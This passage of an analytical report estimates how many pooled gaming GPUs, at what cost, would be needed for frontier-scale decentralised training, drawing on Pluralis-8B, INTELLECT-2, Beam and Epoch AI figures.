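To see how much the unreliable machines harmed learning, Pluralis trained a reference model on the same data in a dedicated cluster. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed slightly above the reference model's and was more jagged early in training. Machine departures and failed averaging rounds therefore did little damage at this scale.

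The reference run used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either one hurts training. In Janson and colleagues' tests, the compression did hurt training. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, so there is no comparison for the second half of the Pluralis-8B run.

A much better test would be to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens. Comparing the two models' losses would show how much the compression, the averaging and the unreliable machines together raised the loss.

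### From 240 cards to 29,000

The whole pool had the rated speed of about 240 RTX 4090s. Over 40 days, it used 9,600 card-days to perform 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 325 times as large, so it would take 3.1 million card-days, or 31,000 cards for 100 days, compared with 29,000 cards in the first estimate.

The two figures were bound to be close, because the first estimate took its 24% MFU from the same run. Their agreement still confirms that the pool ran at nearly its best speed for weeks, which a short speed test can't show.

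The result also depends on how Pluralis counts operations. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP for 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, 16% less than the company measured. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, which the rule leaves out. By this rule, 10^25 FLOP equals almost 390 such runs.

| Basis of the estimate | RTX 4090s for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
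| --- | --- |
| First estimate, 24% MFU | 29,000 |
| Whole run, FLOP as Pluralis counts them | 31,000 |
| Whole run, six operations per parameter and token | 37,000 |
| Average contributor, 30 trillion FLOP/s | 39,000 |

For 10^26 FLOP, all four figures are ten times as high. They assume that a pool about 120 times as large would run as efficiently as this one and that its model would learn as much from each operation.

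### What Pluralis-13B changed

Parts of the Pluralis-8B design were already under strain with 60 outside contributors. Machines found one another through a distributed hash table, a directory they stored among themselves. When the contributors joined, the number of machines roughly doubled, but the directory handled about 60% fewer updates per minute and took nine to ten times as long to respond. Any lookup might have to pass through a slow machine or one that had just left.

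The coordinating machines would also have been hard to scale. Each handled one sequence at a time, so a pool with 29,000 sequences in progress would need 29,000 coordinating machines. Adding more would have enlarged the directory and slowed it further.

Pluralis-13B replaced both parts. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the new design, in which machines in the first stage read the training text and each machine sends its results directly to one in the next stage. Pluralis replaced the shared directory with the Metadata Store, a central service it runs on its own computers. This should scale better, but it makes participants more dependent on the company. The example configuration has 13 stages, with H100s in the first, A100s in the last and RTX 4090s among the cards in between.

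The new design also averages weights every 5 steps instead of every 20. *Agora* suggests averaging more often because, in Pluralis-8B, the weights of a stage's replicas had drifted apart by slightly more than their average changed between checkpoints.

It is not publicly known how well the new design worked. Pluralis's home page lists a technical report on Pluralis-8B but none on Pluralis-13B. The Pluralis-13B run was also too short, at only 5 tokens per parameter, to show how good a fully trained model would be. It used about a sixth as much compute as Pluralis-8B, so the earlier run is still the better test of sustained training.

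### Untested at a hundred times the size

The next table compares Pluralis-8B with the 100-day pool for 10^25 FLOP, assuming that each card holds its full training state.

| | Pluralis-8B | Pool for 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 equivalents | 240 | 29,000 |
| Pipeline stages | 7 | 193 |
| Replicas per stage | 8 to 16 | about 150 |
| Sequences in progress | 745 | at least 29,000 |
| Outside machines at a time | about 60 | nearly all |

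Larger models would ease some of the problems in this run. The output calculation that slowed the last stage would be a much smaller part of the total, and wider layers would give cards more computing to do for each byte they send. But *Agora* lists two exceptions. Splitting a model into more stages lengthens the path of every sequence, and the number of replicas that can learn together doesn't automatically grow with the model. Pluralis limited the run to 16 replicas, so it has no evidence that its averaging works with 150.

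The pool would also need a substitute for the operator's own machines, which did all the averaging in Pluralis-8B. At four per stage, 193 stages would need 772 such machines. On 1.2-gigabit-per-second connections like Pluralis's, they could collect 5% of the weights from 150 replicas in about 75 seconds. That seems manageable for a well-funded organiser. However, the operator's four machines in each middle stage of Pluralis-8B probably also did more than half of that stage's training. An organiser who supplied a quarter of the machines in every stage of the larger pool, as Pluralis did in its middle stages, would need more than 7,000.

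Most of the 29,000 cards would belong to strangers. Pluralis checked participants' software and accounts, but its *Overview* lists defences against people who deliberately disrupt training as future work.

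## Reinforcement learning and data generation on pooled cards

The pooled runs described so far were for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and the machines constantly exchange gradients or weights. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, is much easier to spread over scattered machines. Most of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do on its own with a slightly old copy of the model. It then sends back text instead of gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes, and the proof that the right model processed it takes another 80. A home connection can upload both in under 20 milliseconds.

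### One cycle of asynchronous reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a Prime Intellect run that divided the work this way. Trusted servers trained the model, while outside contributors' machines, called workers, generated the answers. One cycle went as follows:

1. The training servers publish new weights, and relay servers pass them on to the workers in pieces.
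2. The workers generate 16 answers to each of 256 maths or programming questions.
3. Software compares each maths answer with the known solution and runs each program against tests. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
4. Validators check that the workers used the right model.
5. The training servers adjust the weights to make the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

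In the simplest version, the size of the adjustment depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = score − average score of all answers to the same question

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and had the workers generate more.

The process was asynchronous. The workers kept generating answers with old weights while the servers calculated new ones, so the answers came from weights at least two steps out of date. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps had no visible effect on the rewards.

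### INTELLECT-2 and its small gain

The run started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. According to Epoch AI, it used more than 800 nodes. Their hardware ranged up to full H100 servers, and Prime Intellect said that a machine with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part. It's unclear how much of the work gaming cards did.

New weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers. In the main experiment, the workers needed another 29 minutes to produce enough checked answers for a step, and the servers took 21 minutes to train on a batch. Because these stages overlapped, the training GPUs were rarely idle.

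Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training. This ratio probably measures what the GPUs could have done at full speed, rather than the operations they performed. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so a ratio of 4.5 in operations performed would mean that the team discarded more than nine tenths of the generated text.

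Prime Intellect checked the workers' output with a method called TOPLOC. The worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, and a validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Validators also checked that workers hadn't picked easy questions or cut answers short.

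Fingerprints alone don't catch every cheat. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system on the Bittensor network, where some participants had a smaller model write the answer, then ran the text through the correct model to get valid fingerprints. Others changed the first few words to insert the solution. Templar Research responded by checking how likely the correct model was to choose each token, and INTELLECT-2's validators did something similar. Checking answers is still much easier than checking pretraining updates, because a validator can repeat the calculation with little compute.

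The resulting model was only slightly better than the one it started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one question. The team also wanted the model to keep to a requested answer length, but it didn't learn to do this in the two weeks available. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the system works, but weak evidence that it can improve a strong model.

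### SYNTHETIC-2 and INTELLECT-3

A pool can also generate answers for others to train on later. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined within three days and produced four million worked solutions. The software could split the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, into pipeline stages because it was too big for many of the machines.

Gaming cards did little of this work. Servers with eight H100s or H200s supplied 736 of the GPUs. If the other 517 had all been RTX 4090s, they would have provided about a tenth of the pool's rated speed. The published example of a split DeepSeek-R1 also uses two eight-GPU servers rather than a chain of gaming PCs. The RTX 3090s and 4090s more likely ran the smaller models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, that Prime Intellect used to measure each question's difficulty.

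Prime Intellect planned to use the data in its next distributed reinforcement learning run, but it trained its next model in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on a cluster of 512 H200s with 400-gigabit InfiniBand links. For reinforcement learning, the team used 44 servers to generate answers and 16 to train. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token, and scored 88.0% on AIME 2025. Because the model was trained on a single cluster, its success is much stronger evidence about Prime Intellect's software than about pooled hardware.

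### Mostly servers in 2026

Several teams have since run reinforcement learning over ordinary networks, mainly with server GPUs. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on GPUs in up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of a single datacenter with fast links. They also cite Composer 2, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model that the software company Cursor trained across three GPU regions. That run was distributed, but it was run by one company rather than a community pool.

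Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used grail to train 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet. Anyone can generate answers for grail, but doubling output more than doubles a participant's score, so one large operator earns more than many small ones doing the same total work. According to Templar Research, a single A100 with the standard software produced about 128 answers every six minutes, while the top participant in the first version produced more than 7,000.

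The examples on consumer hardware are smaller, and none comes close to a frontier-scale run on pooled gaming cards. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes home Macs that generate answers for one datacenter GPU. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* let people join from laptops, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model in one version, but the company has paused it. *CTRL* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090 gaming cards, but all four are in one computer.

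### Sending new weights to every worker

A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB in 16-bit format. At 200 megabits per second, a worker needs about 43 minutes to download it, or roughly two of INTELLECT-2's training steps. The weights would be two steps old on arrival. By the time the next version finished downloading, they would be four steps old, the longest delay the INTELLECT-2 team tested.

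Most of the download is unnecessary. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay the same after a training step. Reinforcement learning makes very small updates, and 16-bit weights are too coarse to register most of them. The training server's 32-bit copies accumulate these changes until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit values.

The server can therefore send only the weights that changed. In the live runs, this reduced each update from 14 GB to 108 MB, and the workers still had exactly the right weights. Two other teams found the same pattern. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a saving of about 100-fold. Ruan and colleagues measured 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also found that only 1.85% of the weights changed in a 72-billion-parameter model, so the method should work for larger models.

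With a similar saving, an update to the 32-billion-parameter model would take 20 to 40 seconds at 200 megabits per second. A new worker would still need to download the full 64 GB once, but a PC that joins for eight hours could spend more than seven of them generating answers. The joining procedure for Pluralis-8B would have taken nearly the whole session. If the owner switches the PC off, the pool loses only the unfinished answers.

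### Long answers and small memories

A worker generating answers must hold the whole model, but it needs no gradients or optimizer values. It also caches attention results for every token so far, to avoid recalculating them for each new one. For QwQ-32B, the cache takes about 2.6 GB for an answer of 10,000 tokens and 8.6 GB for one of 32,768, INTELLECT-2's maximum. Four 24 GB cards have 32 GB left after loading the weights, so they can generate at most 12 of the shorter answers or three of the longest at once.

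This also makes generation slow. To add one token to each answer in progress, a card has to read all its weights and caches from memory. An RTX 4090 can read its full 24 GB about 42 times per second, so four of them working on 12 answers could generate at most 500 tokens per second. That uses about 5% of their rated arithmetic speed, and with three long answers the share falls to about 1%. The 24% utilization in the first estimate therefore can't be used to calculate how many cards a pool needs to generate answers.

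Larger models are much harder to run on pooled cards. At 4 bits per weight, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB. It needs at least 21 cards of 24 GB, which leaves only 4 GB for all the caches together. Few owners have 21 cards in one place. If the cards were in different homes, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn before the next could start. At 40 milliseconds per transfer, network delay alone would add 0.84 seconds per token. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take over two hours, and one of 65,536 tokens, the maximum for INTELLECT-3, would take more than 15 hours.

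Compressing the messages would not help, because the problem is delay, not bandwidth. Generating more answers at once would raise total output, but each answer needs its own cache. Senghaas and colleagues published new weights about every 25 minutes and discarded answers that spanned more than eight versions. A 15-hour answer would span more than 35. The pool could update the weights less often, or have a small model predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check. But gaming cards are better suited to models that fit inside one PC.

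### How much of the work is generating answers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, provides the best public evidence on reinforcement learning's share of a large model's compute. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token. Reflection pretrained it for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, NVIDIA's newer datacenter GPUs, then used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning.

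| Work | GB300-days | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 135,000 | 31% |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | about 240,000 | 56% |
| Training on those answers | about 54,000 | 13% |

The split between the last two rows comes from Reflection's use of 3.9 to 5.4 generating GPUs per training GPU. The table leaves out the shorter training phases in between. It also counts GPU time, not FLOP. Generation uses a GPU's arithmetic capacity poorly, so its share of the FLOP is probably much smaller than its share of GPU time.

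Beam may not be typical. Reflection believes this was one of the largest reinforcement learning runs by any developer of open models, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish comparable figures. The split between generation and training also depends on the task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a 397-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, using 32 servers for generation and 32 for training. A pool that handled only generation would have done half the work there, compared with four fifths for Beam.

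Still, Beam suggests that a coalition of card owners could do a large part of the work without exchanging any gradients. A GB300's memory is about 8 times as fast as an RTX 4090's and 12 times as large. On that basis, generating Beam's answers would take roughly 20,000 to 30,000 RTX 4090s for 100 days, about as many cards as the first estimate for a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP. This assumes that the cards work as efficiently as a datacenter, but each copy of Beam would need at least 11 cards even at 4 bits per weight, with the same delays between homes.

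The coalition would also need a datacenter for the training itself. Reflection used the equivalent of 1,600 to 2,100 GB300s for that part. Miahi and Belilovsky have shown that separate trainers can share this work by exchanging compressed pseudo-gradients, but only with four trainers and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Why the base model still matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right. If the model fails every attempt at a question, all the advantages are zero and it learns nothing from that question. In a test before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on the original set of maths questions, but improved much more after they removed the questions it usually solved and those it almost never solved. A weak base model would waste most of a pool's work on questions it can't yet answer.

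QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain and seemed to make further training less stable. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger gains would probably need a better base model or better tasks. INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air, a newer and larger base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and was first trained on millions of worked examples, many written by DeepSeek-R1.

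A coalition doesn't have to pretrain its own base model as long as companies keep publishing strong ones. But much of the finished model's ability would then come from datacenter compute the coalition didn't supply. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Beam's pretraining alone took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times as much as Covenant-72B's.

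## The full estimate of cards, money and supply

The first estimate of 29,000 RTX 4090s for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP assumes that 150 copies of the model learn as well as one. Training many copies wastes some compute. Extra cards can make up for this but also add copies, which increases the waste, so an estimate has to solve for the number of cards and the wasted compute together.

For R copies, Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 per eightfold increase comes to R^0.195. One copy of the 289-billion-parameter model takes 193 cards, which gives two conditions:

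cards online = 29,000 × R^0.195

cards online = 193 × R

Both hold at about 510 copies, where the penalty is 3.4 and the pool has 99,000 cards online. For the 10^26 run, the estimate starts from 292,000 cards, with 609 per copy, and rises to 1.3 million cards, with about 2,100 copies and a penalty of 4.5. If each card is available half the time, the organiser has to recruit about 197,000 owners for the smaller run and 2.6 million for the larger one.

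Because of this feedback, anything that doubles the work multiplies the number of cards needed by about 2.4. Halving availability only doubles the number of owners needed, because a card that is switched off doesn't add a copy.

These pools would produce a model as good as one from a datacenter run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A pool could perform 10^25 FLOP with far fewer cards, about 58,000 at half availability, but its model would only match one from a datacenter run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A "10^25 run" could therefore refer to either the FLOP a pool performs or the datacenter run its model matches, and any claim about one should be checked for which is meant.

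### Low, middle and high cases

The table combines the main corrections for a 100-day run. Where two penalties appear, the first is for 10^25 FLOP and the second for 10^26.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful FLOP/s per card | 40 trillion | 40 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Penalty for many copies | 1.6 | 3.4 or 4.5 | 3.6 or 4.8 |
| Spare cards online | none | none | 44% |
| Share of time available | 90% | 50% | 33% |
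| RTX 4090s online, 10^25 | 47,000 | 99,000 | 201,000 |
| RTX 4090s to recruit, 10^25 | 52,000 | 197,000 | 600,000 |
| RTX 4090s online, 10^26 | 470,000 | 1.3 million | 2.7 million |
| RTX 4090s to recruit, 10^26 | 520,000 | 2.6 million | 8 million |

The low case describes a pool of dedicated machines. Its penalty of 1.6 is what Belilovsky and colleagues' results imply for 96 replicas with SPlus, the optimizer that worked best with many replicas. The low case has about 240 replicas for 10^25 FLOP and 770 for 10^26, so it assumes that adding replicas hurts larger models less.

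The high case uses the 30 trillion FLOP/s that an average outside contributor delivered to Pluralis-8B, and the same proportion of spare participants as Covenant-72B. It assumes that owners lend their cards for eight hours a day and that someone has found a much faster way for cards to join the run, because under Pluralis-8B's procedure a card would spend nearly seven of those eight hours catching up.

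The three cases do not subtract network delays separately, because the measured speeds already include time spent waiting. They also assume that compressing the messages between cards 100-fold does not harm learning.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the middle case for 10^25 FLOP.

| Change | RTX 4090s to recruit |
| --- | --- |
| Compression wastes three quarters of the compute | 1.1 million |
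| Cards available 25% of the time | 394,000 |
| 30 trillion useful FLOP/s per card | 278,000 |
| No change | 197,000 |
| 32% MFU | 138,000 |
| Cards available all the time | 99,000 |
| No penalty for many copies | 58,000 |
| Run lasts a year | 39,000 |

Compression has the largest effect on the estimate. Janson and colleagues' test of subspace networks at 1 billion parameters implied a loss of about that size, while Pluralis' own experiments found almost none. Card speed matters much less, although it is the easiest thing to measure and the one companies usually report.

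The organiser has the most control over the length of the run. Extending it from 100 days to a year cuts the pool by a factor of five, more than the extra time alone would, because the smaller pool also forms fewer copies. It would form about 100, which is close to the largest number anyone has tested, though only with a small model.

The penalty could also be much worse than under Epoch AI's rule. Belilovsky and colleagues' results at 512 million parameters imply that, with AdamW, 32 replicas made as much progress per day as about nine perfectly efficient ones, 64 as much as eight, and 96 as much as six. Adding replicas beyond a few dozen therefore slowed the run. If a large model behaved the same way, no number of cards would finish the run in 100 days. The better optimizers didn't reach this point. With SOAP, 96 replicas made as much progress as about 37 perfectly efficient ones.

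### Renting cards, paying for power, or renting a datacenter

Before any correction for copies, the 10^25 run takes about 70 million card-hours, the middle case takes 237 million, and the 10^26 run takes 3.1 billion.

Gaming cards are cheap to rent. In August 2026, Spheron listed the RTX 4090 at $0.34 per hour on the community tier of the rental company Runpod. But the RTX 4090 is becoming harder to find. The cloud company Hivenet has retired its RTX 4090s and rents out the RTX 5090 from €0.75 per hour, according to its *RTX 4090 rental vs RTX 5090* (2026). Trying to rent 99,000 RTX 4090s at once would probably push the price up.

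H100 prices vary more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per hour and cites a market median of $3.39. *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?*, a price guide from the marketplace Vast.ai, lists $2.99 at Runpod, $3.99 at Lambda and $6.16 at CoreWeave. Amazon charges $5.97 for reserved blocks of time, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an index price of $2.82 across several kinds of rental. $3 is therefore a reasonable price for a customer who shops around.

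Meta kept its H100s at 38% to 43% utilization when it trained its largest Llama model, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. At 40%, one H100 does as much useful work as ten RTX 4090s in the pool, so the 10^25 run takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

Gaming cards lose their price advantage once the pool's utilization is taken into account. On paper, six RTX 4090s match an H100 and rent for a total of $2.04 an hour, compared with $3 for the H100. At the pool's utilization, matching an H100 takes ten cards, which rent for $3.40 an hour. Adding the middle case's penalty for many copies raises this to 34 cards, at about $11.50 an hour.

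The organiser could also ask owners to lend their cards in return for the cost of electricity. The table uses 450 watts per PC and a household price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 9 cents per card-hour. A card that often waits draws less than its 450-watt maximum, but the rest of the PC has to stay on too.

| Way of paying | 10^25, low | 10^25, middle | 10^25, high | 10^26, middle |
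| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting RTX 4090s at $0.34 per hour | $38 million | $80 million | $164 million | $1.1 billion |
| Paying owners for electricity only | $10 million | $21 million | $43 million | $280 million |
| Renting H100s at $3 per hour | $21 million | $21 million | $21 million | $210 million |

In the middle case, the pool's electricity alone costs $21 million, as much as renting a datacenter, even though the cards are free. The pool uses 107 gigawatt-hours for the 10^25 run, while the H100s themselves use about 5. If owners paid for their own electricity, the $21 million would shift from the organiser to them.

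The pool compares better with a datacenter if power is cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle case costs about $11 million in electricity. At 20 cents, the low case is also cheaper than a datacenter, but it needs dedicated machines whose owners would probably want to be paid for more than their power.

The income might tempt many gamers to rent out their cards. An owner who rented out an RTX 4090 half the time for 100 days would earn about $400 at Runpod's rate, before the marketplace's share, and would spend about $110 on electricity.

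Datacenter capacity isn't always available either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for rented GPUs in spring 2026 that raised H100 prices by 40%. SemiAnalysis recorded that H100s without a contract were sold out from February to April, and that contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 per hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April. A long shortage would make idle gaming cards more attractive. But in the middle case, the price of an H100 would have to rise almost fourfold, to $11.50 per hour, before renting RTX 4090s cost the same.

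### Gaming cards in one room

Puro-2B, which Luo and colleagues trained on a cluster of RTX 5090s for about $6,900, gives a lower bound that helps separate the extra cost of the cards themselves from that of scattering them. At the same cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $4.2 million and 10^26 about $42 million, much less than renting H100s.

Luo and colleagues based this price on their own hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years, rather than on market rents. It came to $0.31 per card-hour, or about $1,760 per month for a server with eight cards. They write that NVIDIA's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 out of most public rental services, although some private providers confirmed similar prices. They compared their price with market rents for datacenter GPUs, including $4 per hour for an H200, and found that the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much rated 16-bit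 speed per dollar. At Hivenet's €0.75 per hour, that advantage would disappear.

The $6,900 also leaves out networking, storage and staff. A real cluster of gaming cards would run less efficiently with the 289-billion-parameter model, because it would need well over a hundred cards, while a 2-billion-parameter model fits on two to four.

Even so, using the same kind of hardware costs much more when it is spread over thousands of homes than when it is in one room. The rent in the middle case is 19 times the Puro-2B figure. The hourly price is almost the same, so the difference comes from slower work per card and the penalty for many copies. An organiser who could pay for 99,000 scattered cards would do better to put a smaller number in a warehouse.

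### How many eligible cards exist

The best public count of gaming hardware is the monthly survey Valve runs through its game store, Steam. In November 2025, the RTX 4090 was in 0.82% of surveyed systems, the RTX 3090 in 0.43% and the RTX 5090 in 0.34% (Steam, 2025). AMD's 24 GB card, the RX 7900 XTX, was in 0.52%, but all the outside contributors to Pluralis-8B used NVIDIA cards.

The survey gives percentages, not totals. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) puts the number of PCs with Steam at 120 to 132 million. On that basis, gamers own about 2 million cards across the three NVIDIA models, with a combined rated speed equal to that of about 1.8 million RTX 4090s.

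| Case | Share of this stock for 10^25 | Share for 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 3% | 29% |
| Middle | 11% | 144% |
| High | 33% | 440% |

In the middle case, one in nine owners would have to take part in the smaller run. The larger run would need more cards than exist.

The survey isn't precise. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's RX 9070 XT first appeared in the survey in May 2026, more than a year after its launch, with a share of 1.35%. Generic entries such as "AMD Radeon Graphics" may include cards that should be listed by model. The survey also misses cards in PCs without Steam, including those in rented servers, so the true stock is somewhat larger.

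The memory figures for 2026 are especially doubtful. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) reports that 6.19% of gamers had 24 GB or more, over twice the share of the previous November. When 16 GB became the most common size that summer, at 25.9%, the technology site HotHardware suspected a quirk in how Steam audits systems. By November 2026, the share of 16 GB cards had fallen to 17.07% and the share of 24 GB cards was 2.32%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The 24 GB share had been 2.20% a year earlier, so the stock of these cards has probably grown little.

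Not all of these cards are in suitable PCs. Pluralis-8B required 80 GB of main memory, and only 0.63% of systems in Valve's 2025 table had more than 64 GB. That comes to about 800,000 PCs, but Valve doesn't publish how many of them also have a large graphics card. If the two were unrelated, only about 12,000 PCs would have both. Owners of expensive cards are more likely to buy extra memory, so the real number is higher. If one in ten of these cards were in a PC with enough memory, 200,000 PCs would qualify, and the middle case's 10^25 run would need all of them. A pool that kept the whole training state on the cards could drop the main memory requirement.

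Pluralis's limits on upload speed and network delay would rule out more cards, especially outside North America. About a quarter of Steam's users had their systems set to Simplified Chinese in November 2025, so China probably has many of the cards. A worldwide pool would have to tolerate longer delays or group its pipelines by region.

Smaller cards are far more common. The RTX 5070, which narrowly became the most popular card in November 2026 (Schroth, 2026, *November Steam Survey*), has 12 GB. Cards with 12 or 16 GB were in 38% of systems that month, about 13 times as many as those with 24 or 32 GB. Using them would greatly ease the shortage, but a 12 GB card holds the training state of only 0.75 billion parameters. One copy of the 289-billion-parameter model would need at least 385 cards, twice as many as before, and every sequence would have to pass through all of them.

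### Folding@home's two million devices

On whether enough owners would take part, Epoch AI and Gensyn both cite Folding@home. It peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, at 2 million devices according to Gensyn. That is ten times the number of participants the middle case needs for 10^25 FLOP.

The comparison is less favourable in computing speed. Epoch AI's total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, from 100 days at Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, assumes that training would use the devices as fully as the protein simulations did. If that peak were a pool's rated speed and training reached 24% of it, the total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Matching the peak would take about 15,000 RTX 4090s running 76 copies of the model. The penalty would then be 2.3, so the resulting model would match one from a datacenter run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is probably a little too low, because Folding@home's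 figure is closer to delivered speed than to rated speed.

The peak was also brief, and normal capacity was much lower, according to Long (2024) in *Decentralized Training Looms*, a Pluralis essay arguing for this kind of training. Long puts the peak at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half of Epoch AI's figure.

On the other hand, gaming cards have become much faster since 2020. Folding@home's devices averaged about 1.2 trillion FLOP/s each, less than a hundredth of an RTX 4090's rating. A project that attracted 2 million owners of current cards would have much more computing power than Folding@home ever did.

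But a Folding@home volunteer could run a simulation on almost any PC, at any time, without waiting for anyone else. The 5 million participants in SETI@home could work the same way, searching radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life. Gensyn also mentions volunteers who helped train the Go program Leela Zero from 2017 to 2021 by having it play more than 10 million games against itself. These projects are good precedents for generating answers in reinforcement learning, where each machine also works alone, but weaker ones for a pretraining pipeline that depends on 193 cards at once.

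### What Bitcoin paid for

Volunteers might not be enough, so supporters of pooled training place more emphasis on paying contributors. Bitcoin pays the owners of computers that secure its network, and Long cites an estimate that those computers used 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 17 gigawatts on average. In the middle case, a training run needs 44 megawatts for 10^25 FLOP and about 590 megawatts for 10^26, so Bitcoin's payments attracted computers that use far more power than either run would need.

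Epoch AI estimates that almost $30 billion, about what the Bitcoin network's equipment and buildings cost, would build a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. The network's cost is a mining company's figure of $30 million per unit of mining speed multiplied by the roughly 943 units at which the whole network ran.

This shows how much investment a payment scheme can attract, but the machines themselves are useless for training. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips, and as Long notes, mining involves no floating-point operations. Gensyn also concedes that not all computing power is interchangeable. Investors would have to spend the $30 billion again on AI hardware, and they would have little reason to choose gaming cards in private homes.

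Ethereum is a closer precedent, because its miners used GPUs until it abandoned mining in 2022. According to Gensyn, they had several million GPUs at the peak and used about 70 terawatt-hours per year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 70 terawatt-hours per year is an average of 8 gigawatts, or 1,600 watts for each of 5 million cards, around three times what a gaming card draws. But even 3 million GPUs would be more than the middle case needs for 10^26 FLOP.

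Ethereum mining is therefore the best evidence that payment could bring together enough cards. But mining required less of each card than training would, because a card could work on its own with little memory and a slow connection. Ethereum also paid miners in a currency that people wanted to hold. A training pool would have to earn its money from the model or find investors willing to pay before the model exists. Gensyn itself warns of schemes that pay for supply without creating matching demand.

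### A growth trend that 2026 did not follow

Pooled training has grown quickly from a very small base. Epoch AI finds that the largest pooled runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while the largest datacenter runs grew 5-fold per year. If both trends had continued from the end of 2025, pooled training would have caught up in about five and a half years.

The trend hasn't held since. It would have taken the largest pooled runs from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range in December 2025, to about 10^25 by the end of 2026. But the largest known pooled run in early December was still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is growth of roughly 5-fold per year, the same pace as datacenter training, so pooled runs would never catch up at that rate.

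One figure in Epoch AI's article also understates the gap between Covenant AI's network and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The article puts the network at 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than Fairwater. But Covenant-72B's total training compute, averaged over its 91 days of training, comes to only 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 5,000 times slower than Fairwater.

Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate how much further pooled training could grow. It concludes that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It suggests that the rapid growth could therefore last another three to six years. At 20-fold per year, however, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years, so growth would have to slow earlier than Epoch AI suggests.

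### Where Epoch AI and the proponents disagree

Epoch AI partly agrees with the companies building these networks. It doesn't expect bandwidth to limit the size of pooled runs any time soon, and it thinks engineers can solve the problems caused by machines that differ or that join and leave. But it doubts that anyone will gather the compute, and thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

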